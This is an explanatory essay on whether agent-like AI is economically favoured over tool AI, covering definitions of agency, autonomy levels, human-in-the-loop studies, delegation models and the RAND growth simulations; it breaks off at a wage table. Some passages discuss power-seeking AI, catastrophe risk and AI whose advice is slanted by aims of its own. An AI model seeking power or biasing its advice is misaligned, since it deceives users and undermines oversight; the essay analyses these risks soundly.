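# Why agent-like AI may be economically favoured, and whether being an agent is the best way to achieve goals

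## What separates an agent from a tool?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much of a job they leave to people. A navigation app such as Google Maps works out a route and shows it to a driver, who can follow, change or ignore it. A self-driving car also works out a route, and then drives it. The app is a *tool* because it gives information or advice and leaves the action to a person. The car is an *agent* because it selects and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, with little or no human approval of each step. For about fifteen years, people who study the future of AI have argued over which sort will prevail, and over whether being an agent is the better way to achieve goals. Both debates depend on exactly how agents differ from tools.

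The best-known answer comes from a review of a charity that worked on the dangers of machine intelligence. Holden Karnofsky, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both programs begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they already hold. A tool then explains the result to its user: what the action is, what it would probably lead to, which other actions also score well. An agent executes the action. The idea goes back to an exchange of emails a year earlier, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in which Karnofsky sketched the calculation for the programmer Jaan Tallinn as a few lines of code. In mathematical notation the sketch amounts to

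$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; U\big(f(a, D)\big)$$

Here *A* is the set of possible actions, *D* is a fixed body of data, *f* predicts the outcome of an action from those data, and *U* scores the outcome by what the user asked for. For a route-finder, *A* contains the possible routes, *f* estimates how long each would take, and *U* gives quicker routes higher scores. The tool reports the highest-scoring action, *a*\*, while the agent carries it out.

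In this formula, the prediction function and its data make up a *world model*, which is information that can be used to predict the effects of possible actions. *Deliberation* is running the calculation at the moment of choice to compare the predicted results of alternatives. A system that contains a goal, a world model and a search over actions has *agent structure*. On Karnofsky's account, the tool has that structure too, and its program differs from the agent's only in the last line.

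Tallinn objected that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by connecting the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and performs the answer. Karnofsky conceded that the extension was probably easy, but doubted that people would want it. Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone hooks the car up to it, which Karnofsky called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Tallinn has so far been right about the engineering. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the standard design for an AI agent, which couples a foundation model (a large, general-purpose neural network of the kind behind chatbots) with a loop that observes an environment, plans, calls other software (which engineers also call "tools"), updates a memory and checks the outcome. Without the loop, the same model just answers questions.

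The loop also adds repetition, which the two-step picture leaves out. Karnofsky's data set is fixed, so the calculation happens once, but a driverless car has to keep observing, acting and recomputing. If it computed every turn of the wheel before departure, it could not respond to traffic at the first junction. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, add that a driverless taxi would be useless if the passenger had to specify every action on the way, and that the car must make split-second decisions with no time to consult a human controller.

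### Three properties that come apart

A self-driving car combines three properties that discussions of agents often conflate. It has *autonomy*, since it acts without approval. It is *goal-directed*, meaning that it adjusts its behaviour to reach the same outcome when circumstances change, such as by taking another road if one is closed. And its route planner, at least, has agent structure. Simpler systems have only some of these properties.

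A thermostat has autonomy because it switches the heating on and off without human input. It also shows a narrow sort of goal-directed behaviour, since it keeps a room near the same temperature on mild and freezing nights. But it only follows a rule that turns the heating on below the set temperature and off above it. It has no world model and does no search, so if an electrician wired it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep chilling a cold room indefinitely.

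A chess program has the structure of an agent but may lack the autonomy. It uses the rules of the game to predict the position after any sequence of moves, then searches through many sequences and scores the results. But a player who uses it to study a game sees a list of moves with scores and decides what to play. Karnofsky's examples included the chess program Rybka and Watson, which spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could as easily have displayed its top candidates and let a person choose.

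Writers also mean different things by a goal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues call a chess AI goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They don't apply the term to a language model that has only learned to reproduce the patterns of human text, until further training gives it goals. They define a goal by preference, while the definition above uses behaviour, which has the advantage that an observer can test for it by changing the circumstances and watching what happens.

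Some robots act alone but do little else on the list. The chapter *Designing Agents* in David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a factory robot that paints car parts. It senses that a part is in position, then runs through its predefined motions. If a different sort of part arrived, the robot would not detect the difference and would have no way to handle it.

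A robot that learns by imitation is a harder case. Suppose engineers record a person clearing a table several hundred times, then train a neural network to turn camera images into similar arm movements. They don't tell the network the goal or design it to compare alternatives. If a cup is a little to the left, the robot will probably still pick it up, because the recordings include cups in many places. If the table is much higher than any in the recordings, the robot may repeat the usual motions and close its gripper on air. The robot is more goal-directed the further its competence extends beyond what it copied. Whether training has produced something like a goal and a search inside the network is a separate, unsettled question.

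Published definitions of an agent differ. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, includes anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, so the thermostat and the painting robot both qualify. A 2023 definition requires actions that consistently further goals over an extended period "without their behavior having been specified in advance", which rules out the painting robot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account separates autonomy from efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Chai and Railton list goal-directedness, planning and autonomy as three of seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees. For agents built on language models, *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) separates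 independent operation from goal persistence, which means trying other ways to reach a goal when the first attempt fails. These last three accounts differ in detail, but all treat acting alone and pursuing a goal as different things.

### Fixed in advance, or worked out on the spot

The thermostat's rule, the chess program's search and the imitating robot's network are all *policies*. A policy is the rule, in whatever form, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. The term is standard in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote the field's main textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes such a system's task as learning "how to map situations to actions".

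A system with a policy may have a response ready for an observation, or it may deliberate before acting. Responses that a programmer, training or evolution has fixed before the moment of choice are *built-in behaviour*. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) contrasts a standard reinforcement-learning system, which maps observations directly to actions, with its own design, which adds a space for reasoning between them. There the system can plan and check sequences of actions before any of them affects the outside world. Most practical systems combine built-in behaviour with deliberation. A car might brake by a built-in response when the vehicle ahead stops short, and deliberate about whether to take the motorway.

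Poole and Mackworth describe the mixture more exactly by classifying computation according to who does it and when. Design-time computation is the designer's work in creating the system. Offline computation is what the system does before it has to act, including learning and compiling background knowledge into a usable form. Online computation is what the system does between observing its environment and acting in it. For a self-driving car, engineers choose the sensors and write the software at design time. The software then learns offline from recorded journeys. When the car detects a fallen tree, it computes a way round it online. A related term, *runtime computation*, covers all the computation done while a system is in use, rather than while people are designing or training it.

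With today's neural networks, design time and offline are hard to tell apart, because a company trains a model once and then ships many copies. Offline and online are still clearly distinct, because anything done before the observation can only prepare for what might be observed.

The painting robot sits at one end of the range. Its makers may put a lot of work into getting the motions right, and the robot then needs almost no online computation. Because the designers know the niche and can exploit its regularities, the robot does not have to account for other possibilities. At the other end, Poole and Mackworth place a system that could cope with arbitrary environments and accept new tasks while running. It would have far more information about the particulars of its situation than its designer did. They suggest that humans may be the only existing example, and that even humans need time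 to adapt. Chai and Railton describe the same trade-off in animals and machines. "Wired-in" behaviour requires less thought and works well in situations that recur, but it is less flexible when the situation changes.

How much a system computes at run time doesn't determine whether it acts on its own. A route-finder works out a route as it runs but leaves the driving to its user, while the painting robot acts alone with very little computation.

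### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees. The car industry has long used a scale of six levels, from a human driver who performs every task to full automation. For software, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. The paper illustrates them with a single request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, its software and its working environment the same at every level.

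At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an *operator* who decides what to look for and in what order, while the system suggests search terms, summarises a report on request or completes a line of code. A *collaborator* edits a plan the system has drafted and divides the work with it, perhaps handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis, and can take back any task at any time. A *consultant* gives directions and preferences to a system that plans and works by itself for long stretches. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may be unable to take over. An *approver* only signs off on steps that need permission, and an *observer* only watches the system work.

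Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from capability, because the model stays the same from level to level. A very capable system has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a system that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day without supervision. Their levels add three intermediate settings between Karnofsky's two options, reporting and executing.

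A *human in the loop* is a person who must approve or carry out steps before a process can continue. Someone who only observes is not in the loop, because the process continues whether or not they are watching. Removing the human does not by itself give a system much latitude. Many companies use AI in a *workflow*, a sequence of steps fixed in advance, with a model carrying out some of them. For example, one model call might sort an incoming complaint and another might draft the reply, which ordinary software then sends. This workflow runs without human approval, but the model never chooses the next step.

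Any single scale therefore leaves something out. *Active Inference* (2026), a paper on how to describe agency in AI systems, objects to linear levels of autonomy because autonomy has several dimensions, and cites the US standards agency NIST in support. The objection is fair, since the five roles measure how much the user is involved, but not how well a system copes with changed circumstances or what it contains. User involvement is still the right measure for questions about the cost of human approval.

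### Three claims about agents

The expectation that AI will become more agent-like rests on three claims. The first is economic, that buyers and competition favour systems that act over systems that advise, so autonomy spreads. The second is that selecting systems for success at goals tends to produce agents. *Selection* here means any process that keeps the systems that score well, such as training, evolution or market competition. The strong form of this claim is that selection produces agent structure as well as behaviour that looks agent-like. The third is that working out what to do on the spot beats behaviour fixed in advance. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true. Customers might pay well for autonomous machines that run entirely on built-in behaviour, and training might produce excellent planners that companies sell only as advisers.

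The claims developed in the replies to Karnofsky. One reply, *Tools versus agents*, accepted that tools are very good at finding routes but argued that agents are much more useful for complex plans, especially those involving research and experiments. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compared tools with oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; and sovereigns, which have an open-ended mandate to act in the world. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle could be either a tool without goals or an agent under constraints, so a system that only answers questions may still have goals. In 2016, the essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools in the market and would also be more intelligent.

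Skeptics made new arguments around 2019. The researcher Rohin Shah questioned in a series of posts whether advanced AI had to pursue goals at all, and *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services instead of a single goal-seeking mind. More recent arguments concern products already on sale. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that AI labs are deliberately building agents because their users want them.

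## Why pay for an AI that acts when one that advises would do?

People usually want advice for what they can do with it. A driver who opens a navigation app wants to arrive, and an investor who pays for stock tips wants to make money. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen bases the economic case for agents on this observation. A driver with the best possible route might still spend an hour at the wheel, which a self-driving car would free for other things. If two systems choose equally good actions, the one that also carries them out saves its buyer some work.

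A human in the loop adds delay and expense and sometimes makes mistakes. As the AI gets better, that person accounts for a growing share of the remaining delay, expense and error. Branwen therefore expects buyers to prefer agents unless they are "considerably worse", and thinks a firm might accept an agent inferior in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper. This argument does not depend on Branwen's other claim, that agents also think better.

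### The slowest step

The point about time is an application of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to predict how much faster a program will run if they speed up one part of it:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a report takes 48 minutes to draft and then 12 minutes for a person to check. If an AI takes over the drafting, *p* is 48/60, or 0.8. If the AI drafts ten times as fast, drafting takes 4.8 minutes and the whole job takes 16.8 minutes, a speedup of about 3.6. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the 12 minutes of checking, so the speedup can't exceed five.

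| Drafting speed | Time for whole job | Speedup | Checker's share of the time | Further speedup from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 min | 1 | 20% | 1.25 times |
| 2 times faster | 36 min | 1.7 | 33% | 1.5 times |
| 10 times faster | 16.8 min | 3.6 | 71% | 3.5 times |
| 100 times faster | 12.5 min | 4.8 | 96% | 26 times |

The last column shows why the pressure to remove the checker grows. Dropping the check saves only a fifth of the time at the original speed, but almost all of it once drafting is a hundred times faster. Branwen's example is high-frequency trading, in which firms compete to place orders within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast.

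Speed matters less in most work. Amdahl's law describes how long one job takes from start to finish, and the buyer of a quarterly report may not care whether it takes 12 minutes or 17. A firm can also produce as many reports as it likes by hiring more checkers to work in parallel, but it still pays for 12 minutes of someone's time on each one. So even when speed doesn't matter, checking sets a minimum cost per report. The firm can lower that minimum by checking only a sample, but this lets some mistakes through.

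### Does the person still improve the result?

Keeping a person involved may be worth the time and wages if they make the result better. "Advanced chess", in which each side is a human player working with a chess program, was an early test. Branwen describes how the human's role shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players below grandmaster level were leaving most of the play to the program, but still won games by choosing well among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings before the game.

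Chess suits machines unusually well because its rules and goal are exact. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers a wider range of tasks, pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper draws 370 comparisons from these experiments and expresses each as an effect size called Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

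The combinations of people and AI did better than people working alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of -0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combinations outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54.

One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same experimental design. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. Together they were right 69% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI again 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

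A stronger AI is harder to improve on, partly because it leaves a reviewer fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If the AI is right 73% of the time, every hundred answers include 27 wrong ones and 73 right ones, so the reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to break even. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must be at least 99 times as likely. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reports a similar problem in seven sets of clinical data. People and AI together could outperform either alone, but only if they corrected enough of each other's errors, and strong AI systems tended to produce a "dominance trap".

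These experiments test AI as a tool fairly directly, since in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after hearing from the AI. They are a limited guide to what firms should buy, because they included only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, which leaves out work that only a combination can do. Most of the tasks were also decisions between fixed options. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, the combinations did slightly better than either alone, but with only 34 comparisons, the difference could be due to chance.

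Newer AI has not reversed the main result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 with outlying experiments removed. The 2024 finding that people benefit from working with an AI they outperform looks less secure, because the improvement over their own performance was no longer large.

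Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. In most of the earlier experiments, both had made the whole decision and the person had then picked an answer. The 2026 figures can't establish that dividing the work caused the improvement. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 2024 data and found another reason for optimism. People seemed to work better with AI when they received explanations and also found out whether their decisions had been right. An experienced doctor or engineer gets that feedback over years, but a participant in a short experiment often doesn't.

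The 2026 study itself used AI agents without having people check all their work. The agents screened 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages, and a second AI from a different developer checked separate samples. Few research teams would have time to read that much themselves every time they updated a review. But with only samples checked, nobody knows exactly how many errors remain, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for larger independent audits.

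### Delegating to a biased adviser

The experiments test whether a person's judgement adds anything to an AI's, but not whether the adviser is honest. An adviser who gains from a particular answer may slant the advice, and economists have worked out when it is better to let such an adviser make the decision. Their theory builds on a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. *The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) works through a simple version of that model, motivated by the case of financial advisers who earn commissions.

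An investor must choose a number *a*, such as how much to invest. The best choice for the investor, *x*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the adviser knows *x*. The investor's loss is the squared error, (*a* − *x*)². The adviser wants the investor to choose *x* + *b*, where *b* is the adviser's bias. If the investor delegates the decision, the adviser always picks *x* + *b*, and the investor loses *b*².

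Asking for advice works less well than one might expect. If the investor believed every report, the adviser would exaggerate by *b*. An investor who knows this will discount the report, which gives the adviser a reason to exaggerate further. Crawford and Sobel showed that only vague advice survives, such as "low" or "high". The investor responds to "low" by choosing the middle of the low range, and to "high" by choosing the middle of the high one. At the boundary between the ranges, *x*₁, the adviser must be indifferent between the two messages, so the adviser's favourite choice there has to lie halfway between the investor's two responses:

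$$x_1 + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{1+x_1}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad x_1 = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is at 0.3, and the adviser can credibly convey only which of the two ranges *x* is in. The low range has length 0.3 and the high range 0.7, and the probability that *x* falls in each equals its length. The average squared error within a range is its length squared, divided by 12. The investor's expected loss is therefore (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031, with advice, compared with only 0.01 with delegation.

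With a bias of 0.3, the investor should instead keep control. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser can't credibly convey anything, so the investor ignores the advice and chooses 0.5, for an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. Delegating would lead to a larger loss of 0.09. The two losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289. Between 0.25 and 0.289, the investor should delegate even though the adviser's advice is worthless, because an adviser who makes the decision will at least use what they know.

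The investor can also delegate within limits. Ottaviani notes that the best limit forbids any choice above 1 − *b*, which reduces the expected loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3. At a bias of 0.3, that is 0.054, well below the expected loss from either keeping control or delegating without limits. A spending cap on an AI agent works the same way.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal (the person with the right to decide) does better to delegate to a better-informed expert unless their interests conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. Keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. On the face of it, that counts against having an AI propose and a person approve. However, *Informational control and organizational design* finds that if the principal can limit how precisely the expert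 learns the facts, communication beats delegation when the two sides' preferences are fairly close.

All these results assume an adviser who chooses words strategically, which a plain tool need not do. A route-finder, for example, can report its estimate of the motorway time without inflating it to offset the driver's scepticism. If a tool reports *x* honestly, the user can choose *x* and lose nothing, so honest advice beats delegation to a biased system however small the bias, at least before counting the user's time. The theory favours agents over tools only where the tool's advice would also be biased. This could happen if training had given the AI aims of its own, or if its seller earned a commission on what it recommended.

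Even honest advice is of limited use to someone who never questions it. Ottaviani points out that an investor who follows every recommendation to the letter has in effect delegated the decision. Likewise, a user who approves everything an AI proposes gets the same outcomes as if the AI had acted on its own, but also spends time approving each proposal.

### Overseers who stop paying attention

People in the loop have interests of their own, and may not try very hard. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm that has to give either an employee or an AI the final say over which project to pursue. In the basic version, the AI has the same goal as the firm but only sometimes identifies the best project. The employee prefers a different project, and has to make an effort to find out which project is which. Whoever has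 the final say uses the other's finding if they have none of their own.

If the employee worked equally hard either way, the firm should always give the AI the final say. But employees have less reason to work when the AI will usually overrule them, and Athey and colleagues worry that they will "fall asleep at the wheel". The firm can then do better by leaving the employee in charge. Suppose the firm values the employee's favourite project 80% as much as its own favourite, the employee values the firm's favourite half as much as their own, and the burden of effort rises with its square. With suitable units, if the AI identifies the firm's favourite half the time, the employee finds their own favourite 75% of the time when in charge and only 50% when the AI is. The firm gets 72.5% of the maximum value by leaving the employee in charge and 70% by putting the AI in charge.

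If the AI succeeds 70% of the time instead, the firm gets 76.5% with the employee in charge and 77.2% with the AI in charge, so authority should pass to the AI. The choice hardly matters near that point, but the gap widens as the AI approaches perfection. In the model, the firm sometimes has a reason to use a *less* reliable AI than it could have, because this keeps the employee alert. It would be odd to ask engineers for a less reliable AI, and a competitor with a nearly perfect one would not need to.

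*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists similar failures among people who oversee AI in research. They become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs, then miss the AI's errors in unfamiliar cases. They also intervene needlessly in work that the AI does better. These failures weaken the case for keeping a human in the loop, but they don't show that the AI is safe without one.

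### Does the AI need the goal?

Rohin Shah argued that a buyer who wants an outcome doesn't need an AI that is itself goal-directed, because it is enough for the person and the AI together to pursue the goal. A person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only as far as that evening. Together they might complete a ten-year project, although the AI never had an aim that lasted longer than a day.

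Shah conceded that if the AI were much more intelligent than its user, the user would probably do best to hand over most decisions, and the AI could then look mostly goal-directed after all. Greater speed also gives users a reason to hand over more. Ten minutes of instructions are a small part of an eight-hour day, but if the AI becomes a hundred times faster, it finishes the day's work in about five minutes, and the instructions take up two-thirds of the total time. The user then has a reason to set goals for a week or a month at once. Still, Shah's point separates acting without approval from holding on to a goal for a long time, which the economic argument tends to treat as the same thing. The AI in this example is already an agent, since it works all day without approval, but its makers and users can choose how long it keeps a goal.

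Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considered systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that understand the world well enough to see what they could do with more power over people. Carlsmith thought there would probably be strong incentives to build such systems, mainly because they would be so useful. Running a business or a programme of experiments means choosing actions for their effects in situations that nobody has met before, often with little room for trial and error. The available techniques might also make such systems cheaper to build than the alternatives, which Carlsmith compares to people who want tables having an incentive to make flammable ones if flammable wood is the cheapest material.

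Carlsmith also gave reasons for doubt. Many valuable tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, don't seem to need this kind of planning, though plenty of others do. Specialised systems may also be more efficient than general planners, as specialised workers are in a factory. But Carlsmith argued that specialised systems can together form a planner. To automate a chief executive's strategic work, a company might use one system to propose plans, another to predict their effect on earnings, a third to predict whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and others to carry them out. Together, these systems would pursue the company's long-term profits even if none did so alone.

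People could fill some of the roles in that arrangement, especially oversight, and Carlsmith regarded this as a useful check. But as the other parts got faster and more sophisticated, the people would become "a greater and greater drag" on the whole, so the economic argument also applies within a single system.

The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked these properties, which was another reason to doubt that the economy would favour them. Carlsmith noted at the time that this might only reflect what engineers were able to build, and the agents that ran the 2026 review suggest that engineering limits were at least part of the explanation. Developers might also hold back because such systems are dangerous or might deserve moral concern. Carlsmith answers that not everyone will give these worries the same weight, and that competition favours those who give them less.

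Carlsmith's most persuasive caution is that there is a poor track record for claims that an AI will need some ability because humans use it to do the same task. Self-driving cars, for instance, manage with much less understanding of their surroundings than one might have expected. The economic argument is therefore stronger when it predicts that buyers will want less human involvement than when it predicts how the systems they buy will work internally.

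### What keeps people in the loop

Some errors cost so much that even an inefficient check is worthwhile. A check is worth paying for when the cost of the error, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, exceeds the cost of the check. If 12 minutes of a checker's time costs £8 and reduces the chance of a serious mistake from 3% to 1%, the check is worthwhile whenever the mistake would cost more than £400. A typo in an internal report rarely costs that much, but a wrong dose of medicine can cost far more. A reviewer who introduces more errors than they correct, as people did with the hotel reviews, adds expense and makes the result worse.

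Fast systems can also fail faster than people can react. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. Branwen sees the episode as a sign of how strong the pressure to automate is, since no firm in that business could keep many people in its loops and stay profitable. But people in the loop might also have limited the loss. Branwen accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters, or fear of many copies of a system failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields.

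Liability can be a reason to keep a person involved even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. When an AI recommends a drug and a doctor signs the prescription, the patient, the hospital and its insurer know who is liable. Without the doctor, they may have to argue over whether the hospital, the developer or the company that supplied the data is to blame. A law or an insurance contract can require a human signature. The relevant comparison is then between the doctor with the AI and the doctor without it, and human-AI combinations do well on that comparison. But a doctor who signs hundreds of recommendations a day may be liable for them without making patients any safer.

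People are also hard to replace when nobody can write down exactly what the AI should aim for. Athey and colleagues point out that an AI can pursue a firm's objectives only if someone has defined them and put them into digital form. A hiring manager may notice qualities in an applicant that don't appear on a CV, and might struggle to list them in advance. Someone planning a wedding may not know that they dislike a venue until they see it. The person's involvement is part of working out what the task is, so a faster AI doesn't make it unnecessary. A faster AI may make the person's time more valuable, because they can look at twenty options in the time it once took to prepare two.

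## How much is autonomy worth, in models and in the market?

If an agent saves its buyer time and trouble, an economy full of agents should produce more than one that uses AI only as an adviser. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much more by comparing two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace workers and researchers entirely, and firms can run as many AI workers as their computers allow. Sytsma chose these as extremes, not as forecasts.

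### Inside the RAND model

Both worlds start with the same people, machines and technology. In Tool World, output depends on human workers alone:

$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,(A\,L_H)^{1-\alpha}$$

*Y* is the economy's output, *K* its stock of machines and buildings, and *L_H* the number of human workers. *A* is the level of technology, which makes each worker more productive. The exponent *α*, which Sytsma sets at 0.35, governs how much output depends on capital and how much on labour. Agent World adds AI workers to the human ones:

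$$Y = K^{\alpha}\,\big(A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

Each of the *L_AI* agents does the work of *ω* people, where *ω* is between 1 and 10. The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware. Society invests between 0.3% and 10% of its output in that hardware, which gets 15% cheaper every year. This creates a loop in which agents raise output, some of the output buys hardware, and the hardware runs more agents. After a "takeoff" date between 2026 and 2030, falling prices also increase the number of agents that each unit of hardware supports, which is how Sytsma represents AI systems that build more AI systems.

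Technology improves faster when more researchers are at work, but more slowly as it advances, because new ideas get harder to find. Sytsma takes the strength of this effect from past data, which imply that when technology doubles, an economy needs around 1.4 times as many researchers to keep the same rate of progress. In Tool World, AI assistance multiplies each human researcher's output by between 1.1 and 1.9. In Agent World, AI researchers join the human ones, and each is equivalent to between 1 and 20 people.

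Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges.

| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Its output in 2045 averaged 3.55 times Tool World's, which Sytsma rounds to 3.6. The report's conclusion gives the looser figure of "roughly three times".

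Even three times is much more than most of the simulations suggest. After twenty years, an economy growing at 5.8% a year is about 2.1 times as large as one growing at 2.0%. At the median rate of 4.6%, it is only about 1.7 times as large, though that is still a very large gain. The average is higher because in a few simulations Agent World's output ends up several orders of magnitude above Tool World's.

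### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World "unsurprising", because the model defines Tool World as limited by the growth of the human population and removes that limit in Agent World. The equations restrict tools in other ways too. If an AI halves the time a lawyer needs to draft a contract, Tool World's output doesn't change, because tools raise output only by helping researchers improve technology. Tools also don't get better when society buys more computers, because each simulation fixes at the start how much they help researchers, while the number of agents can keep growing for twenty years.

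The model's assumptions about agents, meanwhile, are generous. Every agent is at least as productive as an average person and can substitute perfectly for one. If people and agents instead needed each other, as studies of recent AI suggest, the human workforce would limit growth in Agent World too, and Sytsma expects that growth would be much lower. The model also leaves out unemployment, political resistance and accidents. It assumes that developers have already made agents safe, so the 3.8 points measure the benefit of autonomy if nothing goes wrong.

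Tool World still came out ahead in about 2% of simulations, by around 0.1 percentage points a year. In these simulations, agents were inefficient and hardware was scarce. In the research equation for Agent World, human researchers have AI colleagues but no AI tools, so when there are very few AI colleagues, Tool World's better-equipped researchers have a slight advantage.

The number of agents a given amount of hardware can run had the largest effect on the size of the gap. Sytsma varied this number by a factor of a thousand, and some simulations ended with fewer than one agent for every ten people while others had thousands of agents per person. By 2045, Agent World was growing at least 15 percentage points a year faster in simulations where AI came to make up at least 90% of the research workforce, but the difference was small where AI's share stayed below a quarter. Sytsma infers that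 partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. But agents are cheap and plentiful in the simulations with mostly AI researchers, which also speeds up growth in the rest of the economy. The comparison therefore can't show how much an economy with expensive agents would gain from having them do its research.

### What tools would have to offer instead

Tools might have advantages that the model leaves out, such as a lower risk of catastrophe or more human control. Sytsma calculated how large these would have to be to make up for the lost output. He measured this as the percentage increase in Tool World's output, spread over the whole period, that would make a planner indifferent between the two worlds. The calculation discounts future output by 8% a year.

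A planner who dislikes risk only a little would need an increase of 23%. At that discount rate, Tool World's output over the twenty years is worth about 12 times 2025's output, so 23% of it comes to 2.8 times 2025's output. A very risk-averse planner would need only 10%, or 1.2 times 2025's output, because they give little weight to the few simulations with explosive growth. These are one-off totals, not yearly costs. They rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times annual output if the difference in growth continues after 2045.

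Sytsma considers the threshold modest compared with the stakes of a catastrophe. Someone who would give up 100 years of output to avoid a catastrophe should prefer tools if they reduce its probability by more than 2.8 percentage points. Someone who counts only the twenty years of lost output would need a reduction of about 23 points to prefer tools. Given this estimate, the choice depends on how likely and how bad a catastrophe would be, which the growth model does not address.

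### Who gains when AI can work alone

Sytsma's model treats the economy as a single producer and leaves out how income is divided. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models that division. In its economy, each worker spends their time on one job, which involves a problem of unknown difficulty. People differ in knowledge, measured as the share of problems a person can solve alone. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver" for help, which takes some of the solver's time. A solver can help a larger team if its members know more, because they ask less often.

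In Ide and Talamàs's model, all AI agents have the same knowledge. Autonomous AI can do jobs itself as well as advise, while non-autonomous AI can only advise, so it produces nothing unless a person brings it a problem. They assume there is more computing power than people could ever use for advice, so when AI can't work alone, the surplus sits idle and the price of computing power falls to zero.

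A worked case shows what this does to wages. Following one of the paper's illustrations, let people's knowledge be spread evenly from 0 to 1, let each request for help take half the time of a job, and let the AI be able to solve 85% of problems. The value of a finished job is 1. Suppose also that there is enough computing power for three AI agents per person. The paper's equations then give these results per person:

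| | No AI | AI that only advises | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of the least knowledgeable | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Wage of the most knowledgeable | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |
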